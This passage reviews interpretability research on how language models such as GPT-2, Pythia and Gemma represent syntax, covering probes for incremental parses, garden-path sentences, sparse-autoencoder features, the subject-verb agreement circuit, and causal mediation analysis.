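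These edits changed the hidden states in every layer and at every word where the approximation predicted a difference. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the hidden states at the words that moved, success dropped substantially. For replacing one word with another, local edits worked almost as well as full ones. GPT-OSS-20b therefore seems to spread information about structure over many words. Dropout within a single hidden state cannot fully address this kind of redundancy, which is another reason to distrust null results from edits to one or a few words.

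Such extensive edits come close to giving the model a different sentence, which makes their success less surprising. The edits do show that the vectors capture the structural information the model needs for the task. But the model was explicitly instructed to rewrite a sentence, and a model may use structure for that task that it doesn't use when predicting the next word.

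## Editing unfinished parses in left-to-right models

GPT-2 has to predict the word after "even though the band left the party" while "party" could still be either the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause. The parse edits in BERT targeted a complete tree, which is reasonable for a model that sees the words on both sides of a gap. A left-to-right model has no complete tree at this point, so an edit needs a target that can represent an unfinished parse.

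In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022), Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues built three probes for unfinished parses and used each to edit GPT-2's hidden states. In some layers, edits made with one of the three raised the probability of continuations that fit the chosen reading of an ambiguous sentence. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), Hanna and Mueller studied similar sentences without assuming any parser. They found syntactic features for both readings, along with many features that only detect particular words.

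### A parser state as a stack

Eisape and colleagues first fitted the ordinary structural probe to GPT-2. On GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the probe's distances correlated with tree distances at 0.85, the same as for BERT-base. When GPT-2 has read as far as "party", the probe's tree links "party" to "left". The hidden state of the next word, "went", is closer to that of "party" than the hidden state of "left" is, so the minimum spanning tree links "party" to "went" instead. GPT-2 computed the hidden states of "party" when it read that word, and later words cannot change them, so the tree changes only because the state of "went" was added.

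A spanning tree joins all the words, though, so it cannot leave "party" unattached until the next word settles the matter. It also gives no indication of how likely the other parse is. Eisape and colleagues therefore turned to a type of parser that keeps its unfinished work on a stack, a list that it changes only at the top. Each item is a word together with everything already attached to it. The parser has three actions:

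- LEFT-ARC (attach left) makes the top word the head of the word below it, and removes the lower word from the stack.
- RIGHT-ARC (attach right) makes the lower word the head of the top word, and removes the top word.
- GEN (generate) puts the next word on top.

These are the steps for "the band left the party", leaving out "even though" and an artificial root at the bottom of the stack:

| Action | Stack afterwards (top word last) |
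|---|---|
| GEN, GEN | the, band |
| LEFT-ARC | band |
| GEN | band, left |
| LEFT-ARC | left |
| GEN, GEN | left, the, party |
| LEFT-ARC | left, party |

The two readings differ in the next action. RIGHT-ARC makes "party" the object of "left". GEN leaves "party" unattached, and if the next word is "went", LEFT-ARC makes "party" the subject of "went".

However, GEN does not exclude the object reading. In "the band left the party that was raging", the parser must attach the relative clause to "party" before it attaches "party" to "left", because RIGHT-ARC removes "party" from the stack. A high probability for GEN is therefore only rough evidence for the subject reading.

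### Three probes for a partial parse

Each probe uses GPT-2's hidden states to assign a probability to each of the three actions. Eisape and colleagues trained the probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text. The probes differ in what they assume about how GPT-2 stores a partial parse.

The geometric probe assumes that the structural probe's distances and depths contain the answer. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the top two words on the stack and $d$ is the probe's distance, then

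$$P(\text{GEN}) = \sigma\left(\frac{d(s_1, s_2) - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the threshold is. If $\tau = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$ (invented values), GEN has a probability of 0.27 when the distance between "left" and "party" is 1, and 0.73 when it is 2. The rest of the probability goes to the two attachments, mostly to the one that makes the deeper word the dependent.

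The stack-based neural probe feeds the hidden states of the same two words into a small network. It assumes these states contain enough information to choose the action, but not that they encode it as distances. The third probe has no stack. It combines a record of the actions so far with attention over the hidden states of all earlier words, so it makes the weakest assumptions.

The stack-based neural probe built the most accurate parses. The no-stack probe predicted individual actions better but built worse trees, and Eisape and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's syntax may be stack-based without being geometric. That conclusion seems too strong, because the parsing program maintains the stack and selects the two hidden states that the probe's network receives. Good parses show that two words' hidden states are enough to tell how the words are related, which could be true of a model that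 has nothing like a stack. Hanna and Mueller also think a language model is unlikely to encode the specific mechanism this probe assumes.

### What the edits changed

Eisape and colleagues edited partial parses by moving the hidden states in small steps that raised a probe's probability for one reading, much as Tucker and colleagues had done with complete trees in BERT. They trained separate probes for the edits with a dropout rate of 0.4, which improved the results. They made one edit towards each reading at every layer, then measured the probability of continuations such as "went on."

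Edits through the stack-based neural probe shifted the predictions in the expected direction for both readings, in several layers of both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, but edits through the other two probes did not. The geometric probe was also a worse parser, so its failure does not rule out that GPT-2 uses syntactic distances.

The largest effect was at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, where the edit towards the subject reading raised the probability of matching continuations by "~8 fold (3 nats)". These two figures are inconsistent, because 3 nats is a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, while eightfold is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats. Either the unit or the factor must be wrong, and the paper does not give enough detail to tell which.

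Eisape and colleagues call their effects small in absolute terms, which could be true of either an eightfold or a twentyfold increase. If a continuation starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, these increases raise it to 8 or 20 in 10,000, so GPT-2 would still nearly always continue in some other way.

Eisape and colleagues also measured two control continuations, one that fits both readings ("that was raging") and one that fits neither (a full stop straight after "party"). The edits changed the probabilities of these controls in ways that were hard to interpret, which suggests that the edits altered more than the choice between the readings. The parser's rules may partly explain this, because an edit towards RIGHT-ARC closes off "party", and a parser in that state could not attach "that was raging" to it. They mention that a different set of actions might represent partial parses better.

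### Syntactic features and word detectors

Hanna and Mueller looked for anything in the model that affects the choice between two next words, without choosing a structure in advance. Their examples were garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a parse that later words rule out. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the bill is the object of "signed", while "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. After "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop fits the object reading and "was" fits the subject reading. Pythia-70m, their main model, preferred the object reading for the first type of sentence and the subject reading for the second.

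They used a sparse autoencoder, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did to edit grammatical number. It rebuilds each vector from a few active features, in this case out of 32,768. Because so few are active at once, many features respond to something a person can name, such as a certain word or the end of a clause.

For each feature, Hanna and Mueller estimated how much setting it to zero would change the difference between the two next-word probabilities. They kept the 65 most influential features for the "politician" sentences and 155 for the "guitarist" sentences, and labelled them by hand.

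Most of these features were word detectors in the first few layers. One was active only on "the" and affected the choice of reading, even though that word should favour neither. The syntactic features were mostly in the upper layers. One marked places where a subordinate clause could end, another marked subjects of embedded clauses, and a third marked objects and nouns after prepositions. Some features had no clear interpretation.

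The lists are far from complete. A faithfulness score of 1 would mean that the selected features alone reproduce the full model's preference. The score was 0.20 for the "guitarist" sentences. It was 3.48 for the "politician" sentences, probably because many features that favour the object reading were missing. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand.

To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller fixed groups of features at chosen values while Pythia-70m ran. In the "politician" sentences, they turned subject features on and object features off at "bill", and moved the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". This reversed the model's preference, and the opposite changes reversed it in the "guitarist" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each type, so it does not depend on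 the few examples used to find the features.

In the larger Gemma-2-2b, the edit again reversed the preference in the "politician" sentences. In the "guitarist" sentences, it made the full stop more likely than "was", but their probabilities were only 0.004 and one in a billion. Over 99% of the probability was on other words, so the edit probably also did some general damage.

Sparse autoencoders also have a weakness with garden-path sentences. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared sentences like "The old man the boat" with near-identical controls like "The sailors man the boat". Although the two sentences have the same structure, the similarities among the words' feature lists differed drastically between them. A component that captures what can be predicted from earlier words hardly changed. A single word's feature list can therefore be a poor guide to the structure of the sentence.

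### Are both readings active at once?

In the ambiguous sentences, features for the object reading and features for the subject reading were both active in the upper layers of Pythia-70m, with average values between 0.27 and 0.41. At least some sentences must have had both readings active, because on average more than half of the features in each group were active, which is impossible if no sentence activates both groups. The average values alone don't show this, since they could also arise if some sentences activated only the object features and the rest only the subject features.

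Hanna and Mueller checked this with Eisape and colleagues' stack-based neural probe, which they retrained on Pythia-70m. The probe favoured an object link in the "politician" sentences and GEN in the "guitarist" sentences, and gave both options a moderate probability at every layer except the last. (They call the object link LEFT-ARC, although under the definitions above it is RIGHT-ARC, and their appendix contradicts the main text on this point. The results for unambiguous sentences suggest that only the name is wrong.)

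The probe provides weaker evidence than the features. It usually gave some probability to both options even when the verb allowed only one, as with "rejected", which needs an object. GEN is also compatible with an object whose modifier is still to come, so the probability of GEN overstates support for the subject reading.

The probe relied partly on the same features as the model. Hanna and Mueller compared the features that most affected the probe's choice with those that affected the next word. In layers 3 and 4, where the syntactic features are, the probe shared 35% to 45% of the model's influential features, when chance would give almost none. The overlap was 60% to 80% in the initial word vectors. An accurate parse probe therefore misses more than half of the model's influential features in the layers that matter most for syntax, which could help explain why edits through such probes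 have small effects.

### What happens to the reading that turns out wrong

If a model builds a parse, it could reuse it to answer questions. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", Hanna and Mueller asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Pythia-70m gave the same answer to nearly every question, so they used Gemma-2-2b, which answered 83.3% of questions correctly for "guitarist" sentences and 70.9% for "politician" sentences.

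The features behind these answers barely overlapped with those behind the next-word predictions. Shared features made up 0% of all features in either list for "guitarist" sentences and 0.2% for "politician" sentences. Many of the influential features promoted "yes" or "no", including some that were active on words like "Certainly". Low overlap is not surprising when both lists are incomplete and the outputs differ. Changing the syntactic features hardly affected Gemma's accuracy, which is better evidence than the low overlap.

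Models seem to draw on the abandoned reading when they process later text. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters on sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which at first reads as if the man hunted the deer. After such a sentence, the models were more likely to treat a noun in the next sentence as an object. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

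Ding then used activation patching to find where this effect comes from. Replacing the hidden states of "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence with a comma after "hunted" left 37% of the effect across nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" left the whole effect. The models had computed the states of "the deer" before reaching "ran", which rules out "the deer" as the object of "hunted", and later words still attended to those states.

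A linear probe could tell from these states, with 96% to 99% accuracy, whether a noun was a subject or an object. But moving the states along the probe's direction reduced the effect more than moving them along random directions in only three of seven models. The information about the noun's role that the models use for later text is spread over more than one direction.

### A partial parse or a mixture of cues

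Both studies of unfinished sentences found that the model has information about the two readings before it reaches the deciding word, and both changed the next-word probabilities by editing that information. These results could arise because the model holds one or more unfinished trees, each with some weight, and bases its predictions on them. They could also arise from many separate features, some syntactic and some not, that each favour one next word or the other without forming a tree.

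A model's surprisal at the word that resolves an ambiguity is not enough to show that the model held both readings. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested language models with a built-in parser. Keeping fewer parses raised surprisal at that word, but the effect stayed orders of magnitude smaller than in humans, even when the parser kept only wrong parses.

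The two accounts predict different results when an edit changes only one feature. In a tree, the role of "bill" and the end of the clause depend on each other, because the clause ends at "bill" if "bill" is the object and at "signed" if it is not. If the model builds a tree, turning off only the object features should also move the end of the clause in later layers. If it uses a mixture of cues, the clause-end features could stay the same. Hanna and Mueller changed all these features together, so their result fits both accounts.

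The word detectors are not decisive either, because a parser can use words as evidence. For example, "arrived" rules out an object. But if the model builds a partial parse, word detectors should affect the next word's syntactic fit only by changing that parse. Their effect on the choice should then disappear if an experimenter holds the syntactic features fixed. Neither study tested this.

Some existing results favour a mixture. When Eisape and colleagues replaced "left" with "performed", which does not fit with "the party" as its object, "went on" became more probable, as both accounts predict. But continuations that fit the object reading did not become less probable, although they should have if weight had moved from one parse to the other.

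Ding also tried "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which contains the words "hunted the deer" although the deer cannot be the object. In the median model, this sentence had 12% of the garden-path sentence's effect on later text, so most of the effect depends on structure. The figure was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. In these three models, a good part of what might seem to be the effect of a partial parse comes from words that merely look like a verb and its object.

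## The circuit that carries number from subject to verb

Probing starts from a linguistic property and looks for it inside the model, whereas circuit analysis starts from a behaviour, such as choosing "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", and looks for the attention heads and neurons that produce it. A circuit is a small set of these components that together account for most of the behaviour.

A circuit for subject-verb agreement has to register that the subject, "keys", is plural and carry that information to the last word before the verb. A left-to-right model predicts the verb at that word, so the circuit has to make "are" more probable than "is" there.

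Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that 18 neurons and one attention head account for most of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a model with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. Earlier in training, the model relied on different heads. A search of GPT-2 Medium with another method found no single circuit whose removal did much harm to agreement.

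### Number units in recurrent networks

Researchers first traced agreement to particular components in LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one word at a time and carry a memory forward. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the verb's number from an LSTM's states. In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb form, the probes often did worse from the subject onwards, before any attractor appeared. The team then used the probes to adjust the network's states just after the subject, which greatly raised its accuracy.

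Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and found that two had unusually large effects on accuracy. Disabling one cut accuracy from 92% to 48% when the subject was plural and the attractor singular, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". Disabling the other cut it from 87% to 54% when the subject was singular and the attractor plural.

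Neither number unit was needed when the verb came directly after the subject, because other units also encoded number, though only the latest noun's. Another unit tracked whether a phrase separated the subject from its verb. It had strong connections to the two number units, so it could help control when they stored the subject's number.

An LSTM can hold a number in one unit until the verb arrives, whereas a transformer needs an attention head to fetch it.

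### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They measured a model's preference for the right verb with the agreement gap:

$$G^{b} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\ell_b \mid b)}{p(\ell_s \mid b)}\right]$$

Here $b$ is the sentence the model reads, $s$ is its partner, and $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$ are the verb forms that fit each. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all pairs. $G^{s}$ is the same quantity when the model reads $s$ instead, so it is negative if the model gets agreement right.

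To measure the necessity of a set of components $C$, the experimenter replaces their activity with its average over many sentences. To measure sufficiency, the experimenter replaces it with their activity on the partner sentence:

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}} \qquad\qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

On 192 test pairs, Pythia-1b had an agreement gap of 3.48, which makes the right verb typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. For the partner sentences, the gap was −3.48. Averaging the activity of the 18 neurons and the head reduced the gap to 0.76, and swapping in their activity from the partner sentence changed it to −2.29:

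$$\text{Nec} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 0.78 \qquad\qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 0.83$$

The circuit is therefore 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. After the swap, the verb that fits the partner sentence is typically about ten times as probable as the original verb. But with the circuit disabled, the right verb is still about twice as probable as the wrong one, so a component can score high on necessity even if the right verb remains more probable without it.

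### Eighteen neurons and one head

Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, too many to test one at a time at every word. Yao and colleagues ranked them with relevance patching (*RelP*, 2025), which multiplies a neuron's activity by the gradient of the agreement gap with respect to that activity, computed in a simplified, locally linear version of the model. The result only estimates the neuron's effect, so they tested the candidates with interventions.

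Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and respond mainly to plural nouns. One in layer 9 has an average activity of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. Solinsky and Pakhomov's number features followed the same pattern.

Head 7 in layer 13 then carries the number to the last word before the verb. Its output there has 256 dimensions, but the number signal lies along a single direction. Yao and colleagues found this direction with distributed alignment search, which trains it to carry as much of the causal effect as possible. The direction was 71% sufficient, compared with 68% for the whole head. Swapping the other 255 dimensions slightly strengthened the original preference.

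The remaining eight neurons act at the last word, in layers 14 and 15. Three make the right verb form more probable. One of them is active after plural subjects and raises the probability of "are", "were" and "have". The other five work against agreement, and disabling all five together increases the agreement gap by about 25%. It is unclear why the model has them, but Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted the circuit to reflect how the model works.

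The 18 neurons come from about 115,000 at the same positions and in the same layers. Intervening on all 115,000 and the head gave 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency, each only five points more than the small circuit. Yao and colleagues also replaced the activity of all the neurons outside the circuit with activity from random sentences. The agreement gap stayed at about 3.5 even when the subjects of those sentences had the opposite number. This is good evidence that the 18 neurons carry most of what the MLPs in this part of the model contribute to agreement.

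The head alone, though, is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. Once an experimenter has fixed the head's output, the subject neurons can affect the verb only by other routes, so the score for the whole circuit is weak evidence of what those ten neurons do. Tests of subject neurons without the head give better evidence. In those tests, the top 31 neurons in the ranking were together at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient.

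The circuit also leaves out the first MLP, in layer 0. Averaging its activity at the subject made Pythia-1b much worse at predicting the verb, while doing the same to the layer 5 MLP had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that the layer 0 MLP may compute the subject's number. If so, their circuit explains how the model amplifies and carries the number but not how the model first computes it.

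A head in layer 15 also carries number from subject to verb, but more weakly. The main head takes some of its information from the preposition, roughly half as much as it takes directly from the subject. Lasri and colleagues had found a similar indirect route in BERT.

Yao and colleagues made several choices by hand. They combined neurons from the ranking with some from an earlier analysis, for 21 candidates in total, then dropped three whose removal made little difference. They also chose which layers and words to include, and they say a smaller or better circuit may exist. Choices like these can fit a circuit too closely to the sentences used to find it, so it matters how well the circuit works on other sentences.

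### Other sentences, and one failure

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia text, such as "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences of the first type, so these results suggest that it is fairly general. It also worked with new subjects (82% sufficiency) and 36 new verbs (85%). Sufficiency was higher, at least 95%, when they put the circuit's activity from a sentence with a relative clause into one with a prepositional phrase.

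The relative clauses are an easier test than they may seem. The noun inside them is always singular, so it is an attractor only when the subject is plural, and the verb inside them is in the past tense, so it gives no competing cue to number. The Wikipedia test has only 80 sentences, but it includes long phrases between subject and verb that the templates lack.

The circuit did much worse when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and the swap reduced the agreement gap from 3.70 to 0.56 but did not reverse it. Adding an adjective or an opening phrase such as "At the office" did not cause this problem.

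Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons at the last word work only when that word ends a noun phrase. Pythia-1b still chooses the correct verb form after the adverb, so it must use other components there. The circuit is therefore only one of the ways it chooses a verb form.

### How the circuit changed during training

EleutherAI published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which are copies of their weights saved during training. Yao and colleagues used these to track the training of Pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m, each started from different random weights. They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. At step 512 of 143,000, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because they all preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject.

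Pythia-1b got 99.0% right by step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, when it made errors only in sentences with an attractor. The circuit changed much more than the accuracy. The table's second column gives the number of top-ranked subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures. The other columns give the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Subject neurons | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
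|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The number of neurons fell steeply, then levelled off with some ups and downs. The counts are estimates, since Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. A second way of ranking the neurons showed the same concentration.

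Of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. To see which attention head each neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activity while blocking one head at a time. During training, the neurons' effects gradually moved from the layer 15 head to the layer 13 head.

Most of the Pythia-410m models also ended up using fewer neurons. In the eight that trained smoothly, the count fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. In the other two, the count rose again after sudden setbacks in training. The leading head changed in six of the ten models, in no consistent direction, and none of the ten kept the same top three heads.

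Pythia-1b's circuit is diffuse and runs through layer 15 at step 2,000, but in the finished model it is sparse and runs mainly through layer 13. This change is barely visible in the model's accuracy. A finding that a certain head carries number therefore applies to one set of weights, and may not hold for another training run or for the same model after further training.

The same caution applies to null results. Disabling the layer 13 head at step 2,000 would have had almost no effect, although the finished model depends on it heavily.

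In all the models, however, a few heads in the later layers carried most of the number information. Hao and Linzen's number flip was also consistent across training runs of BERT. How a model encodes number may therefore vary less between training runs than which components move that information, though nobody seems to have tested both in the same models.

### Similar circuits in other models

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2B for English and Spanish. They patched activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects. One attention head had the largest effect at the last word, and the main direction of variation in its output separated singular from plural subjects.

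Neurons later in the model read this direction, and one of them has a particularly large effect. Positive activity in this neuron favours plural verbs such as "are", and negative activity favours singular ones. In Pythia-1b, separate neurons favour plural and singular verbs, because a neuron's activity in that model can hardly go below zero.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction they had found in English sentences to the head's output while Gemma processed Spanish. Gemma switched from predicting singular verbs to predicting plural ones, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Its other likely predictions stayed mostly the same. The direction therefore seems to encode number rather than particular English verb forms.

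Two related models, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, also each had one head with this role. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the right Spanish verb after both singular and plural subjects, but reversed it only after plural ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that other model families and less closely related languages may differ.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits for Pythia-70M from sparse autoencoder features. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's agreement behaviour, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But some nodes in the smaller circuits are error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoders failed to capture. Removing the error terms for the main hidden states severely disrupted the model, so these circuits depend partly on large components that nobody has interpreted.

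The gap between 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 18 in Pythia-1b is due in large part to the tests used. Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average and measured how much of the preference remained. Yao and colleagues changed only the circuit and left the rest of the model running normally. The first test is harder to pass because the circuit must also include components that do nothing specific to number but that it needs to work. Marks and colleagues also counted individual coordinates of hidden states and attention outputs as neurons, while Yao and colleagues counted only neurons inside MLPs.

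Marks and colleagues labelled by hand the 86 nodes of a circuit for agreement across a relative clause. In one part, features detect the subject's number and directly favour matching verbs. In the other, features that detect phrase and clause boundaries help move the number to the end of the relative clause. The circuit largely overlapped with the one for prepositional phrases. The relative-clause circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it leaves about four fifths of the model's preference unexplained.

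*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) found a much larger circuit in GPT-2 Small for a complicated version of the task than for a simple one. It looked for the attention heads that make the model produce "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". To test each circuit, it replaced the activity of the heads outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. With a single name as the subject, 12 of the model's 144 heads reached 65% accuracy, close to the full model's 70%. A version that combined negation, irregular verbs and other complications needed 125 heads and reached 80%, while the full model reached 100%.

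These figures are weak evidence about how widely subject-verb agreement is distributed within GPT-2. In the simplest version of the task, the correct verb is always singular, so a circuit could do well by favouring singular verbs regardless of the subject. With plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads scored only 53%, against 88% for the full model. Some of the more complicated versions, such as those with a choice between "walk" and "walked", test tense rather than number.

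The subject also ends right before the verb in most of these prompts, so no head needs to carry its number across other words. According to Africa, the poor results are also doubtful, because the search added heads one at a time and could miss those that work only in combination.

### Why a search may find no circuit

In *Uncovering Causal Variables in Transformers Using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied circuit probing to two sizes of GPT-2 and got different results. The method searches each attention block (all the heads in one layer) and each MLP for a subset of weights whose output falls into two clear groups, one for singular subjects and one for plural. The experimenter then deletes those weights and checks whether the model still scores the right verb higher than the wrong one.

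In GPT-2 Small, deleting the weights found in the attention block of layer 6 made agreement substantially worse, both in sentences with one noun besides the subject, such as "the consultant that the skaters like", and in sentences with two. Deleting the same number of random weights did no harm.

In GPT-2 Medium, no deletion of this kind had a large effect on agreement, though deletions at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18 caused small drops. Lepori and colleagues suggested that several blocks may each compute the subject's number, so the model can do without any one of them.

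Both models read the same types of sentences, so the task cannot explain the difference between them. Circuit probing can work on GPT-2 Medium, since it found weights in layer 7 that the model needs to match words like "themselves" to their antecedents. Deleting the weights in an early MLP that register the number of nouns also reduced agreement accuracy nearly to chance in both models. GPT-2 Medium therefore depends on number information, and the null result applies only to the later step of making the subject's number available for the verb.

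The method probably contributes to the null result. It deletes weights from one block at a time, so a second route can make up for the loss. It also counts right answers, and that count can stay the same while the model's preference for the right verb weakens. For example, disabling the main head in Pythia-1b lowers the agreement gap from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%, but the right verb is still typically about three times as probable as the wrong one. Disabling a head this important could therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged in many sentences.

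But the same method did find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, so the models probably differ too. The ten Pythia-410m models have the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Medium and differ from one another mainly in their random starting points, yet the leading head's score at the end of training ranged from 32% to 88%. GPT-2 Medium may just happen to spread the work over several heads.

Redundant routes would also fit Schiffman's result for GPT-2 Medium, where flipping one direction late in the model almost completely reversed agreement. Several heads could write the subject's number into that direction, so removing one head would do little, while changing the direction would alter the signal from all of them. A simple test would be to delete the weights found in layer 7 and those found in layer 18 at the same time. If agreement then fell much further than the two small drops combined, each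 block had been compensating for the loss of the other.

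## Whether agreement depends on sentence structure or only on number

In the Pythia circuit, the word before the verb receives the information that "keys" is plural. The circuit does not explain why this information comes from "keys" and not from "cabinet". If a model uses a parse for agreement, the parse should affect which noun the model picks out as the subject.

The relative-clause edit in BERT is still the most direct evidence that sentence structure affects agreement. Several other studies have found neurons that matter for agreement in many kinds of sentence, but a neuron that encoded only plural number would pass most of their tests.

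### Three ways to find the subject

A model could find the subject by parsing the sentence. It could also rely on position, for example by always using the first noun. Or it could weigh up cues from individual words, such as how close a noun is to the verb and whether it follows a preposition. Simple rules based on position often pick the right noun:

| Sentence so far | Subject of the next verb | First noun | Nearest noun |
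|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | keys | keys | cabinet |
| "The friend that the lawyers" | lawyers | friend | lawyers |
| "Near the cars, the mother of the twins" | mother | cars | twins |

A correct parse gives the right noun in all three sentences, and both position rules fail in the third. A model could also get all three right by adding up cues, if it discounts nouns that follow a preposition. But such a model should become less certain whenever a noun of the other number is nearby, and it should fail on unfamiliar structures where its usual cues are misleading.

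Attractor errors, in which the verb agrees with a noun other than its subject, cannot alone show whether agreement depends on sentence structure or only on number, because a model that uses structure could also make them when its parse is uncertain. Unfamiliar structures are a better test. The Pythia circuit still worked when the sentence opened with a phrase such as "At the office", which is evidence against a strict first-noun rule but not against a mixture of cues.

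### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a change in the input affects the output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues adapted it to agreement in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They first compute a ratio $y$, the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They then swap the subject's number, for example from "mother" to "mothers", keeping each verb form in its original place in the ratio.

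$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{swap}}}{y} - 1 \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{y_{z \leftarrow \text{swap}}}{y} - 1 \qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{swap},\, z \leftarrow \text{original}}}{y} - 1$$

The total effect (TE) compares the two sentences. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of keeping the sentence the same and setting only one component $z$, such as a neuron, to the value it would have had if the subject were swapped. This is activation patching applied to a single neuron. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of swapping the subject while holding $z$ at its original value, so it measures the influence on the verb that does not pass through $z$.

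Suppose that after "The mother behind the cars", a model gives "approves" 30 times the probability of "approve", so $y = 1/30$. After "The mothers behind the cars", it gives "approve" 25 times the probability of "approves", so $y = 25$ and the total effect is 25 × 30 − 1 = 749. If setting one neuron in the first sentence to its value from the second lowers the ratio in favor of "approves" from 30 to 20, that neuron's indirect effect is 30/20 − 1 = 0.5. If changing "mother" to "mothers" while holding that neuron at its original value makes "approve" only 20 times as probable as "approves", the direct effect is 20 × 30 − 1 = 599.

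Finlayson and colleagues average these effects over many sentences, so a few sentences with extreme ratios can dominate the result. The Pythia study's agreement gap largely avoids this problem because it uses logarithms.

### How other nouns affect GPT-2

Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2 on six types of sentence. When the verb came directly after its subject, total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. Adverbs between the two, as in "The father openly and deliberately avoids", made the effects larger, while a phrase containing another noun, such as "behind the cars", made them smaller. "Openly and deliberately" and "behind the cars" are both three words long, so the second noun matters more than the distance.

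GPT-2 Medium preferred the right verb form more strongly when a noun after the subject matched the subject in number. A noun before the subject also had an effect. In sentences like "The friends that the lawyer likes", the plural "friends" greatly weakened the preference for "likes". When the subject was also plural, as in "The friends that the lawyers like", it greatly strengthened the preference for "like". Nouns that a correct parse would rule out therefore still affect the model's choice of verb. A mixture of cues would produce this effect, but an uncertain parse could too.

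### Two patterns across layers

To find where the effect passes through the model, Finlayson and colleagues measured the indirect effect of each neuron and averaged the top 5% in each layer. When the subject was next to the verb, the effect grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, it peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, had the same two patterns. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many orders, had only one pattern. Larger versions of GPT-2 had lower peaks spread over more layers.

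Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, but there may be a simpler explanation. A left-to-right model predicts the verb from the position of the word before it. If that word is the subject, the subject's number is already available there. Otherwise, attention has to copy it from an earlier position. The two patterns they found could then reflect only whether number has to be copied, and would not be evidence about how the model chooses which noun the verb agrees with.

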